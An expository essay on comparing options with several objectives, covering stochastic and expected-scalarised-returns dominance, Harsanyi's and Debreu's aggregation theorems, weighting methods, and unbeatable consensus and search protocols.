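If P stochastically dominates Q, then P's average utility is at least as high as Q's for every weakly monotone utility function. Suppose the possible utilities are 0, 3 and 10. The average utility is 3 times the chance of reaching at least 3, plus 7 times the chance of reaching 10. The outcomes that reach each level form an upper set, so P is at least as likely as Q to reach it. The same argument works for any finite list of utilities. Conversely, if Q is more likely than P to land in some upper set, a decision-maker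 whose utility is 1 inside the set and 0 outside it prefers Q.

There are two other ways to state the condition. In *First-order Dominance* (Martin Range and Østerdal, 2019), P passes against Q if we can turn P's distribution into Q's by shifting probability only from better outcomes to worse ones. M fails against D because reaching (4, 4) from (10, 1) requires raising the second score. In *Some Theory of Stochastic Dominance* (Mosler and Scarsini, 1991), P passes if we can pair its outcomes with Q's so that P's is never worse. The pairing also shows that P's average utility is strictly higher if the utility function is strictly monotone and the two distributions differ, because P's outcome is then better with positive probability.

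Each score is a weakly monotone function of the outcome, so stochastic dominance implies dominance on averages. The converse is false, and M and D are a counterexample. A designer who combines the values in each outcome before averaging therefore keeps every protocol that is undominated on averages, and may have to keep others too.

The test is hard to pass. In one of Martin Range and Østerdal's examples, a distribution fails to dominate another because it gives the best possible outcome with probability 0.15 and the other gives it with probability 0.18. No advantage elsewhere can make up for this. Checking every upper set is also slow. With two values scored in whole numbers from 0 to 10, there are 705,432 upper sets, including the empty set and the whole grid. Martin Range and Østerdal instead treat the test as a transport problem, in which probability must be moved from better outcomes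 to worse ones. For two values, their method takes time proportional to the number of possible outcomes.

### Expected scalarised returns dominance

Hayes and colleagues use stochastic dominance to build a shortlist for users who combine values in each outcome before averaging, but whose utility function is unknown. They say that protocol P has "expected scalarised returns dominance" over protocol Q if, for every increasing utility function, P is at least as likely as Q to exceed each utility level and more likely to exceed at least one. Their shortlist, the ESR set, contains every protocol that no other protocol dominates in this way.

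In Hayes and colleagues' main example, a traveller must choose one of five vaccines, each with invented scores from 0 to 5 for safety and effectiveness. The third vaccine averages 3.8 for safety and 3.5 for effectiveness, so it dominates the first, which averages 3.7 and 1.85. But the first never scores below 2 on safety, while the third has a 20% chance of scoring 1. A traveller who cares most about avoiding severe side effects may therefore want the first, and both belong to the ESR set. Averages alone don't determine this set, so their program learned it by counting how often each vaccine gave each outcome, which took about 120,000 trials.

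Their definition covers every increasing utility function, but the tests they propose for practical use do not. One test compares protocols, for each vector v, by the probability that the result is at most v on every value. This is equivalent to stochastic dominance when there is only one value, but it checks only some of the upper sets when there are several.

Let N be a protocol that gives (10, 10) or (1, 1) with equal chance. On each value taken alone, M and N give the same scores with the same chances, so their averages are also the same. N is more likely than M to score no higher than 1 on both values, and for every other vector it is at least as likely as M to score no higher on both. By this test M dominates N, so the designer discards N. But if we combine the values in each outcome and then average, N scores 5.5 and M scores 1 under the minimum, and N scores 50.5 and M scores 10 under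 the product. Hayes and colleagues present their other practical test as interchangeable with this one, but it compares the chances of dominating each vector and leaves M and N unranked.

The test that discards N is valid for a narrower group of decision-makers, for whom a gain on one value is worth no more when the other is already high. Scott Richard called this attitude multivariate risk aversion in 1975, and Mosler and Scarsini describe it as a choice between lotteries. With the numbers used here, it is exactly a preference for M over N. It counts as risk aversion because N includes the worst outcome, (1, 1). But someone who needs both values to be high, and so uses the minimum or the product, prefers N.

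Welfare economists have a good reason to use the narrower test. Marling, Range and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposing bivariate dominance for social welfare comparisons*, call it lower orthant dominance and use it to compare societies. If the two values are health and income, the probabilities become shares of the population. N is then a society in which the same people have the best health and the highest incomes, and someone who opposes inequality may well prefer M. Some authors use the name "first-order dominance" for this test too, so readers have to check which test an author means.

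Röpke and colleagues add a condition to the narrower test: one protocol must also strictly stochastically dominate the other on some value taken alone. With this condition, M no longer eliminates N, but a slightly improved M that gives (10.1, 1) or (1, 10) still does. Their guarantee, like Hayes and colleagues', requires multivariate risk aversion, which excludes the product they use in their own medical example, though their test does keep the plan the patient wants in that example. A designer who can't rule out a preference for N should use the full test with upper sets.

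Röpke and colleagues show how to shorten the list further. For example, M stochastically dominates a protocol that gives (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal chance, although neither A nor B does. M's average utility can't exceed the better of A's and B's, so every decision-maker with a strictly monotone utility function prefers A or B to this protocol. The designer can therefore discard it, even if she doesn't offer M to anyone.

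### One run or many

Roijers and colleagues recommend averaging first when someone will use a protocol many times and the results add up, and combining first when there will be few runs or the results don't add up. A large number of runs alone therefore doesn't justify averaging first. A clinic may treat thousands of patients, but each patient gets only one result, and one patient's comfort doesn't make up for another's failed treatment.

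Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a power plant. If the law limits the plant's emissions over a whole year, a clean day can offset a dirty one, so the operator should average the values before combining them. If the plant pays a fine for every day above a limit, the operator should combine the values for each day and then average the results.

Between these cases, the right answer depends on how many runs count together. Suppose M tosses a new coin for every run, and the decision-maker takes the minimum of the two average scores over a fixed number of runs. The expected result rises with the number of runs:

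| Runs counted together | Expected minimum for M |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.25 |
| 6 | 4.09 |
| 10 | 4.39 |
| 52 | just over 5 |
| 100 | 5.14 |
| no limit | 5.5 |

M overtakes D at 6 runs and overtakes C at 52. Averaging first is correct only as the number of runs approaches infinity, and here it would mislead someone who planned to use the protocol 20 times.

In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) argue that several periods can matter in the same problem. In their example, three employees share three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. A large dose can do harm in a day, a smaller one over a month, and a still smaller one over years. The daily harm calls for combining the three employees' doses each day, the monthly harm for combining their monthly totals, and the harm over years for averaging each employee's doses before combining them. A limit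 on exposure over three months would fall between the last two methods.

Their figures show that an assignment can meet the daily threshold but exceed the monthly one. If each employee does the task that best suits his or her skill, the daily doses are about 17.5, 10 and 8, all below the daily threshold of 25. But the first employee receives 525 over 30 days, above the monthly threshold of 400.

Mertens and colleagues also trained a program on each calculation and got different schedules. The program that scored single months rotated the employees so that each received about 400. The one that averaged first gave the two most skilled employees less toxic work at the expense of the third. This is weak evidence that the order of calculation made the difference, because the programs also used different learning methods. Under the paper's utility formula, always giving the third employee the most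 toxic task scores nearly 2 out of 3 for a single month, while an even rotation scores only about 1.3. The program that scored single months should therefore have given the third employee the most toxic task too, and its learning method is probably why it didn't.

The problem of several timescales is real even if this experiment doesn't demonstrate it well. Mertens and colleagues mention companies that care about the average time to complete an order, because it determines their costs, but also about the few customers who wait so long that they write bad reviews. Login procedures may be similar, since the minutes that users lose add up over a year, but a single break-in can cause most of the harm.

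A designer can sometimes handle this by adding a separate value that depends on the result of each run. If the third value is the share of runs that score at least 4 on both of the others, M becomes (5.5, 5.5, 0) and D becomes (4, 4, 1). Neither dominates the other, so the designer no longer discards D because of M. But she has to know in advance which standard matters on a single run.

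## When do a decision-maker's preferences imply fixed weights?

A weighted sum gives the same result whether a decision-maker averages first or combines first, but that doesn't give her a reason to prefer the protocols it ranks first. Two theorems derive a sum from assumptions about her preferences. Gérard Debreu's 1959 theorem applies to protocols whose scores are certain, while John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem applies to lotteries, which give different results with known probabilities.

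### Preferential independence

Suppose a decision-maker compares login procedures that differ in security and ease of use but all cost the same. Security and ease of use are preferentially independent of cost if her ranking would be the same at any other shared cost. Her values are mutually preferentially independent if every group of them is preferentially independent of the rest. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) calls preferential independence natural for a single value but more stringent for larger groups, because the trade-offs within a group must then stay the same when scores on the other values change.

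Debreu proved that a decision-maker whose values meet this condition ranks protocols by a sum

u₁(v₁(P)) + … + uₙ(vₙ(P)),

where each function uᵢ converts the score on one value into its worth to her. The theorem also assumes that the scores can vary continuously, that her ranking is complete and transitive, and that a tiny change in scores never reverses a strict preference. Lexicographic order violates only this last assumption, and no function reproduces it. Finally, at least three values must matter to her, a condition that *On Conditional Chisini Means and Risk Measures* (2022) includes in its statement of the theorem.

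With only two values, every strictly monotone aggregator meets the independence condition, because a higher score on one value is always better whatever the other score is. But some of these aggregators are not sums. For example, the minimum plus the sum gives 4 to both (4, 0) and (1, 2), and 3 to both (1, 1) and (3, 0). If it ranked protocols in the same order as some sum u₁ + u₂, these ties would mean that

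u₁(4) + u₂(0) = u₁(1) + u₂(2) and u₁(1) + u₂(1) = u₁(3) + u₂(0).

Adding the two equations and cancelling gives u₁(4) + u₂(1) = u₁(3) + u₂(2), so (4, 1) and (3, 2) would tie, but they get 6 and 7.

With a third value, the same rule violates mutual preferential independence. It ties (4, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 0) at 5, but gives (4, 1, 10) a score of 16 and (3, 2, 10) a score of 17, so the ranking on the first two values depends on the third. When the condition holds, the decision-maker can use a fixed loss on the third value to measure gains on the first. She finds how large a gain makes up for that loss, and the answer doesn't depend on the score on the second value.

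The result is a sum of converted scores, which need not be a weighted sum of the raw scores. For example, if all scores are positive, ranking protocols by the product of their scores meets Debreu's conditions, because the logarithm of the product is the sum of the scores' logarithms. The product ranks C (5, 5) above both A (10, 1) and B (1, 10), which no weighted sum of the raw scores can do. Preferences imply a weighted sum of raw scores only if the decision-maker also trades points at a constant rate, so that a point of security is worth as much ease of use when the security score is 9 as when it is 2.

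Complementary values violate the independence condition. Suppose a designer scores a website's login system on password security, the security of the procedure for recovering a lost password, and ease of use. Intruders attack whichever security measure is weaker, so she adds the lower security score to the score for ease of use. She compares a strong password (8 for security, 3 for ease) with a simple one (4 for security, 6 for ease). If the recovery procedure scores 8, the strong password wins by 11 to 10. If it scores 2, the stronger password adds no protection, and the simple one wins by 8 to 5.

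The designer can fix this by replacing the two security scores with their minimum and treating it as one value. Other models keep the values separate but add terms that depend on several of them at once. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) studies such models because preferential independence is a strong condition that preferences do not always meet in practice.

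### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi wrote about combining the preferences of different people. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, points out that the preferences may also represent one person's competing interests. For values, the theorem has three assumptions:

- Each value comes with a ranking of lotteries by that value alone, and this ranking satisfies the expected-utility axioms. It is complete, transitive and continuous, and it satisfies independence: if P is better than Q, then P with probability p and R otherwise is better than Q with probability p and R otherwise.
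- The overall ranking of lotteries satisfies the same axioms.
- If two lotteries tie on every value, they tie overall. Economists call this condition Pareto indifference.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that a ranking with these properties orders lotteries by their average score on some scale, called a utility. Let v₁, …, vₙ be the utilities for the separate values and V the utility for the overall ranking. Harsanyi's conclusion is that

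V(P) = c + w₁v₁(P) + … + wₙvₙ(P)

for some constant c and fixed weights. The proof has three steps:

1. By Pareto indifference, any two lotteries with the same average on every value have the same average V. The overall average is therefore a function F of the list of averages.
2. Suppose a coin decides between two lotteries with averages s and t, choosing the first with probability p. The new lottery has averages ps + (1 − p)t, and its average V is pF(s) + (1 − p)F(t). So F(ps + (1 − p)t) = pF(s) + (1 − p)F(t).
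3. F therefore changes at a constant rate along every straight line, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does that.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's original proof contains a mistake, which led several later authors to publish their own proofs.

Pareto indifference allows negative weights. Pitis chose this weak condition so that an overall ranking could go against a sociopath's wishes. The weights must be positive if the decision-maker also prefers any lottery that is better on one value and no worse on the rest, and if each score can vary while the others stay fixed. *Measure of Morality* (2025) adds an impartiality condition, that swapping people's utilities makes no difference, which makes all the weights equal. This condition has little appeal for values, because no one has to think that 10 for security and 1 for ease of use is as good as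 the reverse.

Pitis also relates Harsanyi's theorem to results like Debreu's. Both give the total as a sum, but Debreu's may apply a curved function to each score first. If the scores and the total both rank lotteries by their averages, that function must be a straight line.

### Two ways to refuse the conclusion

A decision-maker who cares most about the lowest score can't accept all of Harsanyi's assumptions. Which one she rejects depends on whether she takes the minimum before or after averaging.

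If she takes the minimum score in each outcome and then averages these minimums, her overall ranking satisfies the expected-utility axioms, with the minimum as its utility. But she gives up unanimity over lotteries, because the mixture M, which runs A or B with equal chance, gets 1, while a protocol that always scores (5.5, 5.5) gets 5.5, even though both have the same average score on each value.

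Taking the minimum of the averages respects unanimity, because raising an average never lowers the minimum. But it violates independence, because adding the same chance of B to two options can reverse the preference between them. D (4, 4) scores 4 and A scores 1, so D is preferred. When each is mixed with B by a coin flip, the mixture of D and B averages (2.5, 7) and scores 2.5, while the mixture of A and B scores 5.5.

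Peter Diamond defended a reversal of this kind in 1967. In his example, society can give one person a utility of 1 and the other 0, or toss a coin to decide who gets the 1. Diamond thought the two certain outcomes were equally good but preferred the coin toss, because it gives both people a fair chance. Independence implies that all three options are equally good. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who choose on behalf of others should be at least as rational as people who choose for themselves, and he denied that a lottery has moral value of its own. Diamond's preference is also hard to act on, because if the coin selects A, someone who prefers M to A has the same reason to toss again, unless she counts the chance that B has already had.

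Diamond's objection is stronger when applied to people than to values. A person who loses a fair lottery has at least had a chance of winning, but a value such as ease of use is not owed one. A designer who prefers M to both A and B therefore needs another reason, such as that the results will average out over many runs.

In the 1970s, Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in Harsanyi's sum may not measure welfare. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility describes a person's choices between lotteries, and a cautious person's utility may rise more slowly than her welfare. A sum of such utilities need not be a sum of welfare, so Sen denied that the theorem supports utilitarianism. Harsanyi answered that we can tell how much something matters to people from the risks they will take for it. That is plausible for many choices, but it assumes that caution reflects only the worth of the outcomes, not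 a separate dislike of risk.

Sen's point also applies to values. Suppose a designer ranks lotteries on each value by the average logarithm of the score. Harsanyi's theorem then gives a weighted sum of logarithms, and with equal weights C comes first. The theorem therefore applies only after the designer has rescored each value so that its average ranks lotteries correctly, and it doesn't require a weighted sum of the original scores.

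A decision-maker who can't compare some lotteries has incomplete preferences. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) represents such preferences with a set of utility functions instead of one. It cites a 2015 result by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon that, under the Pareto condition, each of society's utility functions is still a weighted sum of individual ones. The weights may differ between functions, so the decision-maker's preferences may imply a range of weights instead of a fixed list.

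### Parties with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities. A single decision-maker applying her own values has only one set of beliefs, but two companies that commission a protocol together may disagree about both what matters and how often the protocol will fail.

People may agree on a choice for opposite reasons. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) imagines a poor country deciding whether to accept a free bridge to a richer neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to end their traditional way of life. The others want it because they expect it to add a little convenience without threatening that way of life. Mongin argues that this "spurious unanimity" gives an outside observer no reason to favour the bridge, because the citizens' reasons contradict each other.

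*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen considering a duel. Each assigns 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. At 85%, the duel is worth 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 to each of them, so both prefer to fight. If we average their beliefs, each has a 50% chance of winning. If we also average their utilities, the duel is worth −2 whoever wins, so not fighting, which is worth 0, is better.

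Because of such cases, Harsanyi's theorem cannot be extended directly. Mongin reports that if individuals and society all follow expected-utility theory with their own probabilities, and the individuals' beliefs and tastes differ enough, then respecting every unanimous strict preference makes one individual a dictator over society's beliefs or its utilities. Under the strong Pareto principle, no such social ranking exists.

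Gilboa and colleagues avoid this by restricting the Pareto condition. Society must be indifferent between two options when everyone is, but only if everyone assigns the same probabilities to the options' outcomes. They prove that this restricted condition holds exactly when society's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the individual probabilities. The result for utilities follows from Harsanyi's theorem. For probabilities, suppose everyone gives an event a probability of ½. Each person is then indifferent between a bet that pays x if the event happens and y otherwise, and the same bet with the prizes reversed. Society must be indifferent too, so it also gives the event a probability of ½. The rest of the proof extends this to other probabilities.

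*Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* derives the same separate averaging from a different restriction: an agreement counts only if it holds under every belief society considers reasonable.

Averaging probabilities can still fail when people have private information. In Mongin's example, two people each draw a ball from an urn with many black balls and few white ones, replacing it afterwards, and neither sees the other's draw. An observer asks each person how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. If 1% of the balls are white and both people drew white, each answers 1%, because the number is even only if the other also drew white. The average is therefore 1%. But an observer who knows the setup can work out from their answers that both balls are white, so the correct probability is 100%. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a similar objection to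 the restricted Pareto condition, which can require society to hold a preference that everyone would abandon after pooling what they know.

### Weights that shift with the evidence

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers parties who know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20, the whole cake at 30 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. By their own beliefs, a policy that gives Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 to each, while splitting the cake is worth only 20.

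No fixed weights on their utilities produce this policy. If Alice's share of the weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits the cake. Below 1/3 it always gives everything to Bob, and above 2/3 everything to Alice. At the two boundaries it may either split the cake or give it all to whoever has more weight, but at least one of them expects less than 27.

Critch derives what a Pareto-optimal policy must do instead. Because the parties can mix policies at random, such a policy maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some starting weights, where each expectation uses that party's own beliefs. Each expectation is a sum over what the robot might observe. After observing o, the robot should therefore choose the action that maximises

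w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o].

Each party's weight is multiplied by the probability that party gave to the observation. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 9 × 30 = 270, while splitting it scores 200. Over time, control shifts towards the party whose predictions are better. If the parties have the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and Critch's result reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

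The later *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) interprets such a policy as a contract that settles bets between the parties. Mongin calls this kind of agreement spurious. If we average Alice's and Bob's beliefs, the bet is worth 15 to each, which is less than the 20 from splitting the cake. Parties who bargain over their own cake can reasonably bet on their own beliefs, but an official who must answer for the outcome has good reason to refuse the bet.

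### Values with different time preferences

Pitis shows that one decision-maker's weights may also have to change over time. In his example, a person chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and its worth halves for each day she has to wait. A day of work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth of its worth per day. With equal weights, her plans have these totals:

| Plan | Total |
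|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

She plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow she faces the same table with the same weights, so she plays again. She repeats this every day and ends up with the worst plan of the four.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose an overall ranking satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions, gives every value some influence, and is dynamically consistent, meaning that the decision-maker's preferences today about tomorrow's choice match her preferences tomorrow. If such a ranking ignores the past, it cannot handle every combination of discount rates. A ranking that may depend on the past can handle them all by multiplying each value's weight by its discount factor at every step. In the example, the second day's weights become 0.5 for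 play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on scores 2.70, and playing for one more day first scores 2.68, so she keeps to the plan.

The drawback is that the first day's preferences control every later day. Pitis considers this unattractive when tastes change or later decisions belong to another generation. He proposes a compromise, "historical discounting", in which current weights gradually replace the inherited ones. In a version of the example where the person comes to want only occasional play, using current weights alone gives the first day's self 2.635 of a possible 3.2. A slow transition gives her more than 3.1 and still lets later selves play every ten days.

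### How to find the weights

Harsanyi's theorem proves that weights exist but doesn't specify them. One way to find them is swing weighting. The decision-maker imagines a protocol with the worst available score on every value and picks the value she would most like to raise to its best available score. She gives that change 100 points, rates the same change in each other value against it, and divides each rating by the total to get the weights. These apply to scores rescaled so that the worst available score on each value is 0 and the best is 1. In the trade-off method, she instead adjusts one score until two protocols seem equally good, and calculates the weights by setting the protocols' weighted totals equal.

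Both methods use questions about particular ranges. Ralph Keeney has long warned against asking people how important each value is without giving ranges. Nobody can sensibly say whether security matters more than cost without knowing whether the choice is between one break-in a year and a thousand, or between one and two.

In the running example, suppose a point on either value is worth the same to the decision-maker. With all four protocols available, both values run from 1 to 10, so each gets a weight of 0.5. If B drops out, the first value runs from 4 to 10 and the second from 1 to 5. The swings are now 6 and 4 points, so the weights should change to 0.6 and 0.4.

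| Weights after B drops out | A | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted: 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Not adjusted: 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.38 |

A should win, as it does when she adds the raw scores. If she keeps the old weights, C wins instead.

Experiments suggest that people often make this mistake. In an early study, William Gabrielli and Detlof von Winterfeldt asked college students to weight the importance of attributes of apartments and of sites for natural gas plants. The weights hardly changed with the attributes' ranges, according to Monat's *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (2009).

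In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber measured the error. They varied the attribute ranges and compared two ways of obtaining weights, a direct ratio method and a regression procedure. People adjusted their weights too little with both, though the error was smaller with the regression procedure. Monat reports the results on an index that is 0 for no adjustment and 1 for full adjustment. The values ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

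Gregory Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) tested three methods in two experiments. Monat gives these figures for the same index:

| Method | Range sensitivity (1 is full adjustment) |
|---|---|
| Direct importance ratings | 0.12 |
| Swing weights | 0.62 |
| Trade-offs | 0.63 to 0.78 |

Fischer explained the result by proposing that people take more account of ranges when a question makes them compare gains on different values. The result favours swing weights and trade-offs over importance ratings, although even with these methods people did not fully account for ranges.

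That gap can change a decision. In Monat's example, a buyer chooses between an Accord at $16,100, a Saturn at $16,000 and a Cavalier at $15,900. The Accord is best on fuel economy, performance and style. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1. When each attribute is rescaled to run from 0 to 10, the Cavalier scores 7.0 and the Accord 3.0, although the Cavalier costs only $200 less. Fully adjusting the weights for the ranges would reduce the weight on price to about 0.18, and the Accord would win easily. The Cavalier still wins, by about 5.1 to 4.9, with the weights Monat calculates for an index of 0.62, Fischer's figure for swing weights.

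Monat's remedy is to use ordinary importance weights with scales whose ends come from the buyer's experience instead of the options on offer. These weights are right only if the buyer has those same ranges in mind when she gives the weights. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on people's intuitive ranges were no better than the weights people gave for stated ranges. It is safer to ask the buyer to compare the value of moving from the bottom to the top of each fixed scale.

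Trade-off questions can also bias the weights. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, asked 336 people to choose an apartment on three attributes. The trade-off method compares every attribute with one reference attribute, and the choice of reference significantly affected the weights in their study. Using both the most and the least important attributes as references reduced the bias.

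## How is dominance applied when results depend on what others do?

A value vector can list a protocol's scores in different circumstances instead of its scores on different values. A circumstance might be a pattern of equipment failures, a type of opponent or a model of how the world works. P then dominates Q if it does at least as well in every circumstance and better in at least one. Suppose A (10, 1), B (1, 10), C (5, 5) and D (4, 4) are login procedures judged on security alone. The first number is the score against intruders who guess passwords, and the second is the score against intruders who steal phones. C still dominates D, and the other pairs are still unranked.

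A decision-maker with several values needs an entry for each value in each circumstance, so three values and four circumstances make twelve entries. With one value, all the entries are in the same unit, so she needs no exchange rate between units.

This test is stricter than stochastic dominance, which compares only the chances of each result. Suppose a coin toss decides which kind of intruder turns up, and P scores (10, 2) while Q scores (1, 9). P stochastically dominates Q, because P has an equal chance of scoring 10 or 2, and Q has an equal chance of scoring 9 or 1. But P does not dominate Q circumstance by circumstance, because Q does better against phone thieves, 9 to 2. The stricter test needs no probabilities, and a protocol that passes it against another has an average score at least as high whatever the chances are.

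The test assumes that the choice of protocol doesn't affect which circumstance arises. That is reasonable for a power cut, but an intruder who has studied the login procedure may choose his attack to suit it.

### Consensus among computers that may crash

Castañeda, Gonczarowski and Moses (2014), in *Unbeatable Consensus*, compare protocols by which *n* computers, called processes, agree on a 0 or a 1. Each process starts with one of these values. In every round, each process sends messages to all the others, and the messages arrive before the round ends. At most *t* processes crash. A process that crashes during a round may still reach some of the others in that round, but it sends nothing afterwards. A correct protocol meets three requirements:

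- Every process that never crashes decides on a value.
- All processes that never crash decide on the same value.
- If all processes start with the same value, those that never crash decide on it.

A circumstance consists of the starting values and the failure pattern, which specifies which processes crash, when they crash, and which of their messages still arrive. Even with three processes and at most one crash, there are 152 combinations of starting values and lost messages in the first two rounds. The score is when each process decides, and earlier is better. One protocol strictly dominates another if, in every circumstance, every process decides at least as early under the first protocol as under the second, and in at least one circumstance some process decides earlier.

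The task is hard because processes can crash mid-round. A process that starts with 0 might send it to only one other process before crashing, and that process might do the same in the next round. The 0 can pass along such a chain for *t* rounds without reaching any other process. After *t* + 1 rounds, at least one process in the chain must have survived and sent the 0 to all the others. The first protocols therefore always waited *t* + 1 rounds, and no protocol can guarantee a decision sooner.

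Researchers use three notions of an optimal protocol here:

- A *worst-case optimal* protocol never takes more than *t* + 1 rounds.
- An *all-case optimal* protocol is at least as fast as every other correct protocol, for every process in every circumstance.
- An *unbeatable* protocol is one that no correct protocol strictly dominates. It is Pareto-optimal among the correct protocols.

Dwork and Moses found all-case optimal protocols for a version of the task in which all processes must decide at the same time. Moses and Tuttle showed that none exists for the usual "eventual" version, in which processes may decide at different times. In one correct protocol for this version, a process decides 0 as soon as it learns that some process started with 0, and otherwise decides 1 after *t* + 1 rounds. A process that starts with 0 therefore decides immediately. In the mirror-image protocol, a process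 that starts with 1 decides immediately. An all-case optimal protocol would have to decide as early as both, so every process would decide before hearing from any other. Each would have to choose its own starting value, in case every other process had started with that value too, so processes with different starting values would disagree.

Halpern, Moses and Waarts therefore proposed unbeatability as the goal. They proved that for every consensus protocol, there is an unbeatable one that is at least as fast in every circumstance. They also showed how to construct it, but the construction requires each process to do an exponential amount of computing in every round. As a practical example, they offered a simple protocol called P0opt and claimed it was unbeatable. In *Good, Better, Best!*, an earlier version of their work, Castañeda, Gonczarowski and Moses (2013) presented a protocol that strictly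 dominates P0opt. The mistake was in one step of the proof about P0opt, and the general theorem still holds.

### How the newer protocol decides earlier

In both P0opt and the newer protocol, OPT₀, a process decides 0 as soon as it learns that some process started with 0. The protocols differ in when a process may decide 1, which is safe only if it knows that no running process has learned of a 0.

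Under P0opt, a process decides 1 if it has seen that everyone started with 1, or if it hears from the same processes in two successive rounds. It therefore waits when it stops hearing from a process, even if that process could not have passed on a 0.

In OPT₀, each process, here called the observer, checks whether news of a 0 could still be spreading without its knowledge. That would require a "hidden path", a chain with one hidden process at each moment from the start to the present. A process is hidden at a given moment if the observer has received no report of its state at that moment, directly or through others, and has no proof that it had already crashed. If no process is hidden at some moment, there is no hidden path. The observer then knows everything that running processes knew at that moment, and if none of them had heard of a 0, no process can hear of one later.

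Castañeda and colleagues construct a failure pattern in which this makes a large difference. With 12 processes, up to 10 crashes and a starting value of 1 for everyone, it runs as follows:

1. In round 1, process 1 crashes without sending anything.
2. In round 2, processes 2 and 3 crash. Process 2 reaches only process 12, and process 3 reaches everyone except process 12.
3. In round 3, nobody crashes.
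4. In each of rounds 4 to 10, the process with that round's number crashes without sending anything.

Processes 11 and 12 survive, and each finds one more sender missing in every round up to the tenth, so under P0opt they wait until round 11, whereas under OPT₀ they decide after round 3. By then, each has combined what both heard in round 2, which covers the state of processes 2 to 12 at the end of round 1. Process 1 had already crashed, so no process is hidden at that moment, and no running process had heard of a 0. They could not decide after round 2 because, for all process 11 knew, process 1 had told process 2 of a 0 and process 2 had told another process.

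| Protocol | Rounds with no crashes, everyone starting with 1 | Rounds in the pattern above | Rounds in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait *t* + 1 rounds | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| P0opt | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| OPT₀ | 1 | 3 | 11 |

To prove that OPT₀ is unbeatable, suppose a correct protocol is at least as fast as OPT₀ everywhere. A process that starts with 0 must decide 0 immediately. A process that hears of a 0 from another must decide by the time it hears. It can't decide 1, because the sender has already decided 0 and both may survive. So this protocol decides 0 exactly when OPT₀ does. A process can then decide 1 only when it knows that no running process has learned of a 0, and OPT₀ already decides 1 at that point.

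Decision times don't show which value the processes choose, and a designer may care about that. OPT₀ can settle on 0 when 11 of the 12 processes started with 1. The same protocol with 0 and 1 swapped is also unbeatable, as is a third protocol that favours the value most processes started with. A designer who wants the majority to prevail can choose the third protocol, which no other protocol strictly dominates.

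Changing the definition of the task can change which protocol is best. If a database pays out money as soon as one process decides, even a process that decides and then crashes must agree with the others. A process that starts with 0 can then no longer decide immediately, because it might crash before telling anyone. Castañeda and colleagues give an unbeatable protocol for this "uniform" version, in which a process decides 0 only once it knows that a surviving process has learned of the 0. In one case, this protocol takes 1 round, while the fastest earlier protocol takes *t* + 1.

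Castañeda, Gonczarowski and Moses (2016), in *Unbeatable Set Consensus via Topological and Combinatorial Reasoning*, extend the method to tasks in which the processes may settle on up to *k* different values. They found an unbeatable protocol for the ordinary version. For the uniform version, their protocol strictly dominates all previously known protocols, but they don't know whether it is unbeatable.

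### Searching with a prediction that may be wrong

Sometimes a designer can reduce a long list of circumstances to two numbers. In *Search Games with Predictions*, Angelopoulos, Lidbetter and Panagiotou (2024) study a searcher who has a tip about where a target is hidden. They give each search strategy two scores, and lower is better for both. "Consistency" is the worst expected search time if the tip is right, and "robustness" is the worst expected search time whether or not it is right.

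The simplest example has two boxes, each of which takes one unit of time to open, and a tip that points to the first. If the searcher opens the first box first with probability *a*, she needs 2 − *a* units on average when the target is in that box and 1 + *a* when it is in the other.

| Chance of opening the predicted box first | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
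| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

The frontier is a straight line from (1.5, 1.5) to (1, 2). Following the tip with probability below one half is dominated, since it makes both numbers worse. Along the frontier, any improvement in consistency worsens robustness by the same amount, so a weighted sum with equal weights gives all these strategies the same score, and any other positive weights make one of the endpoints best.

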